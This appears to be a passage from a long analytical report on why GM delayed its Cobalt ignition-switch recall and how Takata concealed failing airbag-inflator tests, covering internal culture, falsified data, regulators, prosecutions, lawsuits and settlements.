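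GM's slides from that period listed 23 reports of Cobalts and G5s whose airbags had not inflated, five of them from fatal crashes. They gave low torque as the root cause and a safety recall as the potential action. They also compared the Cobalt with trucks that GM had recalled in 2002 for an electrical fault that could stop the airbags. The 2005 Cobalt had 0.89 reports per 100,000 cars a year, against 0.70 for the trucks. The vice presidents still made no decision on December 17. They asked how much force it took to turn the key, how close drivers' knees came to it, and whether the airbag module could stay active longer after the power failed.

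GM found that a remote control and three keys weighed 92 grams, about a fifth of a pound. Hitting a deep pothole at 25 miles an hour would multiply their pull about 13 times, to 2.66 pounds. A switch that met the specified minimum torque of 15 N-cm would have held, because turning it took at least 2.7 pounds. A switch at 10 N-cm would have turned at around two pounds. An ordinary set of keys and a bad road could therefore turn a weak switch even if the driver's knee never touched the keys. This analysis was good engineering and could have guided the design of a remedy, but GM did not need it to know that the cars were dangerous.

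The official running the process made a better argument for waiting when she warned one of the vice presidents against rushing a decision and announcing a safety problem that GM could not yet fix. The news might have frightened and angered owners, but they could have protected themselves until parts were available by taking everything else off the key ring, which was the advice GM had given its dealers in 2005.

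### Nods, salutes and missing minutes

Valukas reported that people at GM had names for two of their own habits. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", a person crosses their arms and points outward at others to indicate that the responsibility belongs to someone else. Both descriptions are insiders' recollections and do not prove what happened at any particular meeting.

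Some episodes in the record do fit, though. The May 2007 review is close to a nod, because the airbag failures were on the agenda and no work followed. The events of 2013 fit the salute, because each person involved could reasonably believe that someone else was handling the problem. DeGiorgio, the engineer who had secretly strengthened the switch, has said that after his deposition he told his boss and another supervisor what he had found when he took two switches apart. They advised him to let the legal department handle it. The legal department's outside expert was by then studying the same question, and the Product Investigations engineer understood that he should pause his own work until the expert finished.

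NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors, reported in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) that Valukas, who led the investigation, said the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees". He also complained that he could not identify who had made the decisions. One reason was that few notes existed. Some employees told his team that they took none at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to, although none could name a lawyer who had given that instruction. Jennings and Trautman, in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, also list "Don't Take Notes" among the habits GM needed to change.

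Missing notes make it harder to assign blame afterwards, and they may also have slowed the investigation by leaving each new group to rediscover what an earlier one had known. In 2012 an electrical engineer had to search GM's records to find the 2005 bulletin about the loose key. A few weeks later, the senior manager who had supervised that bulletin wrote that he had "not heard of" complaints about low torque since 2005, although GM had reissued the bulletin in July 2011. The U.S. Attorney's Office called his statement inexplicable. He may have forgotten, but that would have been a weaker excuse if the committees had kept minutes.

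### The wait for a complete root cause

GM's investigators wanted to know why newer Cobalts seemed safe before they recalled the older ones. Recalling the wrong cars can leave dangerous ones on the road, and fitting the wrong part may mean starting again. But after the salvage-yard tests of May 2012, the remaining question was which cars the recall should cover, and GM could have begun with those it was sure were defective.

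At a meeting in July 2013, NHTSA officials who did not yet know about the ignition switch told GM that its process looked rigorous, but that the company tended to concentrate on proving that an issue was not a safety defect. An investigator working that way can close a case with almost no explanation, yet needs a complete one before a recall. GM had closed its 2005 case in five days, with much less evidence than it later demanded for a recall.

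### How a first label shapes later evidence

Two studies of other disasters help explain why GM's people held on to their first view of the switch. Dennis Gioia was Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s, when the company began to hear that its small car, the Pinto, was catching fire in rear-end collisions. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), he asked why he had not pushed for a recall. He was handling roughly a hundred recall campaigns, and he coped by relying on what psychologists call a script, a mental routine for recognizing a kind of situation and responding to it. Following his script, he looked for frequent reports or a component that had plainly failed, and the first Pinto fires offered neither. He saw a burned-out Pinto and still voted with his colleagues against a recall. Ford recalled the car in 1978, after he had left.

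Gioia was explaining his own conduct nearly two decades later, and a script reflects better on him than indifference would. But he disclosed his own vote, and his account matches much of what happened at GM up to 2011. The airbag failures were few, each crash had its own circumstances, and none left a broken part behind. GM may also have had a misleading script. The trucks it recalled in 2002 had an electrical "bounce" that could stop the airbags, and the Cobalt investigators spent months looking for an electrical bounce in the ignition switch. They associated a loose mechanical part with the old complaints about stalling.

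The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in 1986. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described how they repeatedly found damage beyond what the design allowed, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. They then judged new damage against what they had already accepted. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that most of those involved were following the rules.

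GM's treatment of stalling looks similar. The company accepted a switch below its specification, then accepted the stalls, and in 2009 an engineer joked about how old the problem was. The comparison does not hold for the airbags. NASA's engineers knew that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle, and argued that they had enough safety margin. The engineers who judged the Cobalt in 2005 did not know that DeGiorgio had approved a switch below its specification, and they never considered the airbags, so they could not have got used to the airbag risk.

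Gioia's and Vaughan's theories both predict that behaviour should change once the label does. At GM the label changed in the spring of 2012, but the company still took 20 months to tell anyone outside. The theories can explain much of GM's recognition delay but little of the decision delay that followed.

### Neglect or concealment?

DeGiorgio's alleged deception, which Fortune suggested was perhaps the most important reason for the delay, certainly slowed GM after 2006. But it does not explain why engineers rejected a cheap key in 2005, or why GM waited another nine months after his deposition exposed the change.

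The main dispute is about intent. Valukas blamed incompetence and neglect, and General Motors presented his findings in *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014) as showing "no conspiracy or cover-up". Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, added that he had found no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Her claim is defensible only in a narrow sense. The engineers who turned down the cheaper key did not think they were trading away safety, but a colleague had told them they were.

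In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reached a harsher conclusion the next year. It said that staff took "affirmative steps" to keep the investigation "offline", outside the regular recall process, until GM could fully package, present and explain the problem. Meanwhile, in October 2012, GM officials told NHTSA that the recall process was methodical and efficient. They did not mention that they had known of a deadly defect for five months and had not put it through the first step.

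Prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM forfeited $900 million and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a firm admits facts and accepts conditions, and prosecutors later drop the charges if it complies. Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late, so prosecutors needed to show another crime, which gave them a reason to stress deception. JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported that no individual would face charges. No court therefore tested what any of these people intended, but GM did admit the facts about the "offline" meetings.

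The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different years. Valukas's finding of neglect fits the period before 2012, when different people knew different parts of the explanation. The prosecutors' case starts in the spring of 2012, when the same people knew all of it. The prosecutors describe a group that expected to announce a recall eventually and kept quiet until it could do so on its own terms. That is concealment, even if nobody planned to hide the defect forever. The division is not exact, since a manager had kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin to avoid NHTSA's attention.

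The Center for Auto Safety disputes that GM's early label was an honest mistake. In a letter to Valukas, the Center (2014) pointed out that GM's Field Action Decision Committee had approved a safety recall for stalling on May 26, 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry. The recall covered certain 2002 Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys, in which an electrical spike could stop the engine. NHTSA had been investigating for over a year and had shown GM a survey in which all 76 owners questioned called stalling a safety hazard. GM approved the recall six days after an NHTSA panel met to consider requesting one.

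The center's letter weakens the claim of innocent misunderstanding. The center noted that the head of Product Investigations, a key figure in the ignition switch case, had submitted the 2004 recall report to NHTSA. At least one person with influence over the Cobalt therefore knew that GM had recalled cars for stalling, though the letter does not show that anyone in 2005 knew about the airbags. GM's defenders could fairly reply that the company gave way to pressure in the 2004 recall without changing its mind about stalls in general. They could add that the spike could leave a car unable to restart, whereas a Cobalt driver could turn the key back. Valukas also claimed only that GM's people generally did not regard a stall in a moving car as inherently unsafe, not that GM treated every stall as harmless.

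The center also concluded that Valukas had designed his report to avoid criminal prosecution, but prosecutors charged GM 15 months later.

### How far up the responsibility goes

GM dismissed 15 employees after the report, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer. Valukas found that Barra and other top executives had known few details of the switch. At a June 2014 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette objected that the report named no one in high leadership as responsible for the failures. She pointed out that Barra had run global product development from 2011, and that the vehicle safety staff reported up to Barra, as did an executive working on the switch, who reported to her directly. Tim Murphy, the subcommittee's chairman, said incompetence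 was in many ways "far more troubling than a cover-up".

Senator Claire McCaskill praised Barra for confronting the problem and called the report "thorough and damning", but asked how the general counsel could have kept his job (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2015).

Valukas answered that his task had been to find out why the recall took so long, and that government officials, and perhaps judges and juries, would decide who was culpable. Nobody has shown that Barra knew of the defect before the recall decision, but DeGette's objection does not depend on that. Senior executives decided who could report a defect, and they left staff free to investigate one for two years without telling the committee that could act on it. Jennings and Trautman describe similar ignorance in the 1960s, when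 GM's president seemed unaware of the lawsuits and press criticism over the unstable Corvair, whose introduction he had overseen.

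## How did Takata keep selling airbag inflators that had failed its own tests?

Takata sent carmakers altered test results for about 15 years, and the carmakers kept buying its inflators because they relied on those results when they chose their airbags. Several Takata executives knew from about 2000 that some of the inflators were failing the company's own tests, whereas the GM executives who could order a recall knew little about the faulty switch.

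### Why the propellant becomes dangerous with age

An airbag inflator is a metal canister packed with solid propellant. In a crash, the propellant burns within a fraction of a second, producing gas that rushes through vents into the airbag. Too little gas leaves the bag too soft to protect the occupant. But if the propellant produces gas faster than the vents can release it, the canister can rupture and throw metal fragments at the occupant.

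In the late 1990s Takata began developing inflators that burned ammonium nitrate. The compound is cheap and gives off a lot of gas for its weight, so the inflator can be small and light. But its crystals change structure as the temperature rises and falls, which makes them expand or shrink. Repeated changes can crack the propellant, and one of them happens at about 32°C (90°F), a temperature the inside of a parked car often exceeds. Takata added a stabilizer to suppress these changes and called the mixture phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate, or PSAN.

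The stabilizer did not stop the ammonium nitrate from absorbing water. NHTSA explains in EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* that heat and humidity can degrade phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate (PSAN) over time. Moisture seeps into the canister, and years of hot days and cooler nights make the compressed propellant porous.

Pores are dangerous because they add surface, and a solid propellant burns at its surface. A larger surface produces more gas each second, which raises the pressure, and higher pressure makes the propellant burn faster. Engineers often approximate the burning rate as a constant times the pressure raised to a power *n*. If gas escapes through the vents as fast as it forms, the pressure is proportional to the burning surface raised to the power 1/(1 − *n*). If *n* is 0.5, for example, that power is 2, so doubling the surface quadruples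 the pressure. An inflator fires too briefly for this balance to hold exactly, but the formula shows why ageing can burst a canister that worked when new.

The damage takes years and depends on the climate. An inflator could legitimately pass a test when new and become deadly after a decade in Florida, while the same model aged far more slowly in Minnesota.

### Tests that the buyers did not run

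Carmakers gave Takata detailed safety and performance requirements, and its American subsidiary, TK Holdings, tested whether the inflators met them. In design validation, it tested inflators of a new design. In production validation, it assembled a limited number of airbag parts on a mass production line and tested those. Once full production began, it regularly tested a sample from each line (lot acceptance testing). It also ran tests after a design change or when a carmaker raised a concern.

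Takata had the most difficulty with two kinds of tests. Ballistic tests measured the energy an inflator released, which showed whether it might underinflate the bag or explode. Effluent tests measured the gases it gave off, which must not poison the people in the car.

Takata compiled its test results into reports that carmakers used to decide what to buy. It usually had to deliver a passing production validation report before it could sell an airbag system. A failed test could therefore hold up a contract and cost Takata money, and Takata's own employees reported the results.

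### "XX-ing" the data

In a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which it signed in January 2017, Takata admitted it had known from about 2000 that certain PSAN inflators did not meet carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. It also admitted that its staff had removed bad results, altered others and made some up in design validation, production validation and lot acceptance data.

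Three executives used "XX-ing" to mean removing or altering bad results. In February 2004 one of them wrote that he was "manipulating" data on an inflator in production. A year later another told colleagues that they had "no choice" but to give a carmaker manipulated data, and the first executive agreed. In March 2005 an executive reported that "XX has been done", and in April he told a junior engineer, "Please do XX." In June one of the executives wrote that they needed to "cross the bridge together".

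The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) of the three men gives more detail, though its claims are allegations rather than admitted facts. It alleges that one executive told a junior engineer to remove ruptures from a production validation report, and that months later a second executive signed an internal comparison of that report with the real results. The comparison included a warning about "data that was incorrectly labeled, or data that does not exist". If the allegation is right, Takata had a written record of its own falsification.

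In its plea, Takata attributed the falsification to "widely-known failing test data and immovable production deadlines". Carmakers plan the launch of a new model long in advance, so if an inflator fails late in development, the supplier can either delay the launch to redesign it or hide the failure. But deadlines explain a single false report better than 15 years of them. Once Takata had begun selling an inflator, an honest report on it could have exposed the earlier lies. By about 2008 inflators were having repeated problems on the road, including ruptures, and prosecutors allege that the executives still withheld the true results to cover up the fraud.

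### Warnings inside the company

Some employees objected to how Takata handled its test data. In a 2004 message found by Senate Commerce Committee staff, an engineering manager at Takata's plant in Armada, Michigan, complained about supplying validation data so that others could "selectively modify" it. Other employees complained to senior managers at TK Holdings about the integrity of the data. Takata set up a compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline in about 2006, when it became a publicly traded company. Neither detected the fraud, although employees often discussed it openly in writing. The people most involved kept their positions or were promoted.

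By 2009 at the latest, Takata's senior executives knew of a report documenting some of the falsified test results that at least one carmaker had received, but the company disciplined nobody until 2015. Those six years are a clear case of decision delay, because the executives could know that a customer had received false safety data without understanding the chemistry or running another test.

How long Takata took to recognize the danger is harder to measure, because the company did not admit to knowing in 2000 that years of humidity would make its inflators burst. Executives may have treated the early test failures as faults in a particular design or batch that they could still correct. That is a weak excuse for hiding the failures, because a rupture in a test shows the danger directly, whereas GM's engineers had to connect a low torque reading to an airbag module before they could see the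 risk. Takata also accepted that if carmakers had seen the true data, they would have refused the inflators or insisted on a solution before installing them.

### Ruptures on the road, 2003–2008

A Takata inflator ruptured in Switzerland in 2003. The company later acknowledged in an internal report that it had not told American regulators, according to Fortune's *Takata Failed to Report 2003 Air Bag Rupture to NHTSA* (2016). In 2004 an airbag burst in a Honda Accord in Alabama, and Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. Takata heard of three more incidents in early 2007, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. Honda began its first recall in November 2008.

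Accounts differ on what Takata did after the Alabama rupture. In November 2014 the New York Times reported two former employees' claim that Takata had secretly tested 50 airbags from scrapyards outside working hours in 2004. They said two of the inflators cracked and executives ordered staff to delete the data. Takata called the report inaccurate and said its tests at that time had concerned torn airbag cushions, a separate problem.

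The facts that Takata admitted in 2017 do not include the secret tests. The admitted emails make the former employees' story more believable, because Takata executives were manipulating other test data in the year the secret tests reportedly took place, but the emails do not confirm it. The case against Takata does not depend on the story, since the company admitted that it knew about ruptures in tests four years before then.

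### How each explanation kept the next recall small

Takata and the carmakers widened the recalls in stages, usually after finding that their last explanation of the ruptures had been too narrow.

| Date | Where they thought the fault lay | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | A small group of inflators from a short production period | About 4,000 Hondas |
| Mid-2009 | Propellant from one press at the plant in Moses Lake, Washington | About 440,000 more Hondas |
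| April–May 2013 | Passenger inflators affected by manufacturing errors at Moses Lake and at Monclova, Mexico | 3.6 million cars from several makers |
| June 2014 | Cars in hot, humid places | Limited regional recalls by several makers |
| May 2015 | Certain driver and passenger inflators across the country | Nearly 29 million inflators by early 2016 |
| May 2016 | All front inflators without a drying agent | 35 to 40 million more inflators |

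Honda's 2008 recall left out some cars with dangerous airbags. In May 2009 an 18-year-old in Oklahoma died when the airbag in one of them, a 2001 Accord, ruptured after a minor collision. Honda expanded the recall to cars like hers that summer.

The early explanations had some basis. In June 2014 Takata admitted that its Mexican subsidiary had mishandled propellant and improperly stored chemicals. Badly made propellant probably deteriorated soonest, so investigators traced the first ruptures to a bad batch. That batch was recalled while better-made inflators kept ageing in other cars. TK Holdings had also kept poor quality-control records, which made it harder to identify the cars with suspect parts.

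But some of Takata's staff knew that it was setting the limits of its recalls too narrowly. In 2013 a manager told the senior vice president for quality assurance that proposed limits on a recall might be "a violation of our moral obligation to protect the public", according to a document reported by Fortune (2016). Senate staff found that Takata had misreported the scope of the defect, which The Detroit Bureau said had probably reduced the number of cars recalled. They also found that employees had altered some test data after the recalls began, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Congressional Investigation Finds Widespread Manipulation of Takata Airbag Inflator Test Data*. Carmakers could not rely on Takata to tell them which inflators had failed and when they were made, which engineers need to know to work out how many cars a fault affects.

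The evidence about Takata's safety audits is less clear. Senate staff reported that Takata suspended the audits at its Monclova and Moses Lake plants in 2009, the year after Honda's first recall, and resumed them in 2011. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Congressional Report on Auto Airbag Scandal Details Lapses at Takata* cites an employee's 2011 email saying that the audits had stopped "for financial reasons". Takata replied that these audits concerned how safely employees handled materials, according to IndustryWeek. If so, they checked workers' safety rather than the finished airbags. But when the auditors returned, they found serious quality problems at both plants.

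Climate was a better explanation than a single press, because humidity does speed up the damage. Takata also used the climate explanation to resist a wider recall. In November 2014 NHTSA called for a national recall of certain driver-side airbags. Takata refused in December, saying that the evidence did not support a recall outside the humid regions. It also argued that under the Safety Act, makers of vehicles and replacement parts decide whether there is a defect, not suppliers of original parts. Takata gave way in May 2015 and declared a defect in inflators across the country.

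Even then, Takata maintained that the only inflators at risk were older designs that had been exposed to extreme humidity for a long time. On June 7, 2015, a side airbag exploded in a nearly new Volkswagen Tiguan near St. Louis. Automotive Fleet reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey wrote to Takata that the incident "directly undercuts" its position. The rupture was a good reason to doubt Takata's assurances, although a single rupture in a different type of inflator could have had another cause.

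In November 2015 Takata signed a consent order with NHTSA, admitting that it had known of a defect and failed to report it in time. It accepted a $200 million civil penalty, with $70 million to be paid in cash and the rest due only if it broke the order's terms. The order also required Takata to phase out PSAN inflators and, by the end of 2019, either prove the remaining ones safe or recall them.

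The narrow explanations also led to inadequate repairs. As long as carmakers blamed manufacturing errors, a new inflator of the same kind seemed a sound replacement. Senator Bill Nelson said in February 2016 that carmakers were "installing new live grenades into people's cars", according to the Congressional Record (2016). In 2018 Canada's transport department announced a second recall of 222,336 Hondas because the first repair had left them with inflators that had no drying agent.

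### What Honda could see

Takata had the test results, while carmakers received reports of injuries in their own cars. Each carmaker therefore knew of fewer ruptures than Takata, which supplied them all. Honda had the most evidence of any carmaker because most of the early failures happened in its vehicles, yet it issued its first recall about four years after the Alabama rupture.

False data explains much of that delay. Takata had reported to Honda that the inflators met Honda's requirements, so a single burst airbag could look like a freak event. If Honda's engineers had seen the true results, they would have known that similar inflators had also burst in Takata's laboratory. False data explains less of the delay from 2007, because Honda then knew of several ruptures and could have tested used airbags itself or paid an independent laboratory to do so.

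Honda also withheld information from the regulator, leaving 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early warning reports. It blamed the omissions on data entry and computer coding errors, and on an overly narrow reading of what counted as a written claim. It said that eight of the claims involved ruptured Takata inflators and that NHTSA already knew about them from other sources. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million in penalties for its reporting failures.

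If Honda's count is right, few of the missing claims involved ruptures, and full reporting would probably not have brought the Takata recalls forward by years. The failure to report was still serious, because the other 1,721 claims could have alerted NHTSA to other faults. NHTSA had already fined Honda and Takata $50,000 each in the 1990s for failing to report faulty Takata seat belt buckles in time, and believed Honda had known of that hazard for at least five years.

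The GM and Takata delays had different causes. At GM, employees each knew part of the explanation, but for years nobody combined what they knew. At Takata, some managers knew about the failures and misled other companies that would have acted on them. Takata's disclosure delay lasted about 15 years, from when it first learned of ruptures in tests to the national defect reports of 2015, and it caused much of the carmakers' recognition delay. Honda's recall committee could have responded sooner to the injuries, but it could not have recovered test results that Takata had deleted from its reports.

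### The guilty plea and the $1 billion

Takata pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud on February 27, 2017, and the judge imposed the agreed penalty of $1 billion and three years' probation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* breaks down the $1 billion as follows.

| Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, for recalls and replacements | $850 million | 85% |
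| People injured by the airbags | $125 million | 12.5% |
| US government, as a criminal fine | $25 million | 2.5% |

The fine was so small because Takata was running out of money. Federal sentencing guidelines indicated a fine between $771 million and $1.54 billion, but prosecutors accepted that the company could not pay that and also compensate its victims. Of the carmakers' share, $481.8 million was for those that had received false data, which equalled Takata's gain from the fraud as calculated by prosecutors. The rest was for all carmakers that had bought PSAN inflators.

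Carmakers received almost seven times as much as injured people because the crime was fraud against Takata's customers. Carmakers had paid over $1 billion for tens of millions of airbag systems that they would not have bought had they known the systems' true condition, and they had to pay for the recalls. Injured people could also sue, though Takata filed for bankruptcy that June. Its competitor Key Safety Systems bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion and renamed itself Joyson Safety Systems. In June 2021 Joyson announced that it had found more than a thousand cases of falsified seat belt test data from the Takata years, which suggests that the habit of altering results extended beyond airbags.

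Takata cooperated extensively with investigators from January 2016. It did not receive more leniency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, because the fraud had lasted about 15 years, involved executives and put drivers and passengers at risk.

In December 2016, a grand jury charged three Takata executives, Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi, with conspiracy and wire fraud. All three were in Japan when prosecutors made the charges public the next month, and a prosecutor said extradition was "discretionary with Japan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)* still listed the case as pending in September 2023. The three men are presumed innocent, and a trial would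 be the first chance to test their account of who above them knew.

### Deaths since the recalls, and the cars still unrepaired

At the time of the plea, American recalls covered 46 million inflators in 29 million vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2017). According to NHTSA, by January 2021 they covered about 67 million inflators, and carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of them. By then the agency had counted 18 deaths in the United States. By December 2026 it had confirmed 28 and listed at least 400 alleged injuries. One count of deaths worldwide was 35 in September 2024.

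The US death count has risen by ten since 2021, years after the defect became public. Takata's concealment cannot explain why those cars were still unrepaired, although far fewer would have needed repair if the company had been more honest. Many are old and have changed hands several times, so carmakers often do not know who drives them. In February 2026 the vehicle-history company CARFAX estimated that more than 5 million vehicles still had defective Takata airbags, according to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). That month Fiat Chrysler's American arm told owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles not to drive them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

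On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 states and territories to require the repair before an owner can renew a registration, pass a safety inspection or transfer a car. EconoTimes identified none that had adopted the requirement. The requirement would reach drivers whom the carmakers' letters miss, but it could also stop people who cannot easily get to a dealer from using their cars.

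The recalls now extend to inflators that contain a drying agent. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with such inflators, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). All 28 confirmed American deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. Honda limited its recall to 14 hot or humid states and territories, so which vehicles are covered again depends partly on climate. This time, independent groups had tested ageing inflators and modelled how the propellant would degrade, and the two carmakers recalled the vehicles before any inflator in them had ruptured.

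## Did legal exposure slow the firms down or force them to act?

Lawsuits both slowed GM down and forced it to act. For years, the company's lawyers confidentially settled claims from injured people and bereaved families over airbags that had not inflated, without getting any cars recalled. But a lawsuit also produced the explanation for the failures that GM's investigators had not found. The evidence on Takata is thinner. In its guilty plea, Takata blamed production deadlines for the falsified tests, not fear of lawsuits, though every false report increased the legal risk of later reporting honestly.

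### One settlement at a time

When somebody claimed damages over a serious crash, an outside law firm, King & Spalding, sent GM a letter evaluating the case. *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (Furman, 2015), a ruling on whether GM could keep its lawyers' papers private, describes the format of these letters. The lawyers set out the facts of the crash, anything about the victim that might win a jury's sympathy, the engineers' findings and the state's law. They then predicted how a trial would end and recommended whether to settle.

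Treating every crash as a separate dispute is a sensible way to価 a claim, but it makes a defect harder to find. GM later identified 22 incidents between July 2005 and September 2012 involving the ignition's Accessory position and airbags that had not inflated. King & Spalding handled two of them. It wrote to GM in November 2010 about the Tennessee crash that had killed a nursing student, and in July 2011 about another Cobalt whose airbags had failed in a frontal collision. Both letters mentioned the electrical "bounce" that GM's engineers suspected but could not reproduce. The lawyers advised settling partly because nobody could rule it out, while the engineers continued to study the unexplained failure.

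GM settled both claims confidentially before they became lawsuits. No opposing lawyer could therefore demand GM's records or question its engineers under oath.

The legal department also stored evidence where engineers would not find it. Valukas told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that GM's claims administrator had put the Wisconsin trooper's 2007 report, which correctly blamed the switch, in a "rumor file". A paralegal sent a copy to NHTSA that year. Nobody in the legal department opened the report again until about March 2014, after the recall.

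### Warnings that stopped below the general counsel

King & Spalding warned in its 2010 letter that the history of GM's investigation could provide "fertile ground" for punitive damages, according to ProgramBusiness' *In Wake of GM Report, Plaintiffs’ Lawyers Begin to Marshal Forces*. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct, and the sums can be many times larger. Senator McCaskill counted four such warnings from outside lawyers between autumn 2010 and April 2013.

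GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, testified that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February 2014, after the three vice presidents had voted for a recall. He confirmed that the board had not heard the warnings either, and that GM had set aside no money for punitive damages. Lawyers below him had the authority to settle large claims. They approved one settlement of $5 million, according to a summary of the Valukas report by the World Socialist Web Site (2014).

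The warnings had so little effect on recalls because the outside lawyers were advising GM on whether to fight or settle individual claims. A settlement removed the risk of a punitive award in that case, but other owners went on driving cars with the same defect. Furman noticed that the lawyers' letters apparently never mentioned NHTSA, the Safety Act or the chance that a verdict might lead to a recall. He took this as a sign that the lawyers were not trying to hide the defect from the regulator. It also suggests that they did not ask, at least in those letters, whether GM had a duty to report it.

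Some of the lawyers did ask about a recall and were told that engineers were "acutely aware" of the problem and doing all they could, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. *A Failure to Start*, an article in the in-house lawyers' magazine ACC Docket, adds that GM's lawyers disagreed about whether spotting safety trends was part of their job. It argues that a junior lawyer who had reported a problem to the right committee might reasonably have thought that was enough, especially while the company was sliding into bankruptcy. This is a fair defence of someone who saw one claim among hundreds, but a much weaker one for the lawyers who had read the outside firms' warnings that GM's slowness might outrage a jury.

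GM's legal staff also had to defend the company's cars while learning about their defects. In June 2005, when journalists were mocking the Cobalt's loose key, GM's safety lawyer wrote that the legal department did not want criticism that it "didn't do enough to defend a brand's new launch", Insurance Journal reported. In 2012, the same lawyer learned that the ignition switch was probably disabling the airbags.

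### Training engineers what not to write

On January 31, 2008, GM held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. NHTSA attached the slides to its consent order of May 2014. Much of the session was good advice, and it covered the common causes of recalls, including failing to recognize problems while they were still small. GM then presented 12 slides on "documentation guidelines", telling the engineers to imagine how they would react if their words appeared in a major newspaper.

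One slide listed "judgment words" to avoid. The Hill's *GM to staff* counted 69 words and phrases. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "widow-maker" and "rolling sarcophagus", and no engineer needs them. But the list also contained "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "safety related". Another slide offered substitutes:

| Instead of | GM suggested |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
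| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defective | Does not perform to design |
| Good or bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

GM's slides discouraged engineers from writing "defect" and "safety", but a carmaker's duty to report begins when it decides that a defect is related to safety. An engineer who followed the guidelines could describe a fault exactly and never write down the conclusion that would oblige GM to act. GM did have a reasonable case for plain description. A note that a crack is 25 millimetres long is more useful to an investigator than the word "flawed", and the slides contained several such examples. GM also used them to tell engineers to make sure that any product risk they identified was addressed.

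The guidelines also covered safety comments from employees who drove company vehicles. Drivers in this group had reported some of the earliest stalls. GM had reviewed ten weeks of the comments and judged that 34 percent contained "inappropriate language". Its examples of unhelpful comments included "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" and a report that something dangerous had almost caused an accident.

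GM had learned from experience that an internal memo could cost it heavily in court. In 1973 a GM engineer named Edward Ivey estimated what fuel-tank fires cost the company. He assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, or $100 million, and arrived at $2.40 for each GM car on the road. A GM lawyer who found the memo in 1981 called Ivey's documents potentially some of the "most harmful and most damaging" the company could ever have to produce. Jennings and Trautman recount that the memo and the lawyer's comment later became central to lawsuits over burned passengers. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded six people $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge reduced.

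In the 2008 session, GM showed a slide quoting a 1999 DaimlerChrysler memo about a survey that NHTSA wanted, to find out why parked vehicles were slipping into reverse. In the memo, a safety manager saw a "significant risk" that the survey would lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". GM presented the memo as a lesson in careful writing, but the main problem was that the manager treated the risk of learning the truth as a reason not to investigate.

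It is unclear how much the training delayed the switch recall. The training came after the most important decisions of 2005, when a manager had already kept the word "stall" out of a service bulletin, and nobody has shown that the Cobalt's investigators attended. The slides are better evidence of an attitude within the company than of what delayed the recall. That attitude may also explain why some staff avoided taking notes at safety meetings. Zitrin, a legal scholar, told Business Standard that a ban on notes was not standard practice among company lawyers.

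In remarks published by NHTSA (2014), the agency's head criticized GM for discouraging words that engineers need. A GM spokesman answered that the company's culture had changed since 2008 and pointed to its new Speak Up for Safety programme, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*. The consent order requires GM to use its training to disavow statements discouraging those words, and this requirement has no end date.

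### What confidentiality and privilege hid

A confidential settlement can keep other victims from learning that someone else had a similar crash. GM in effect conceded this in 2014, when its compensation fund let people who had settled before learning of the defect apply for more money. Legal privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer, and a related rule protects papers prepared for a lawsuit, but neither protects the underlying facts, such as the position of an ignition switch.

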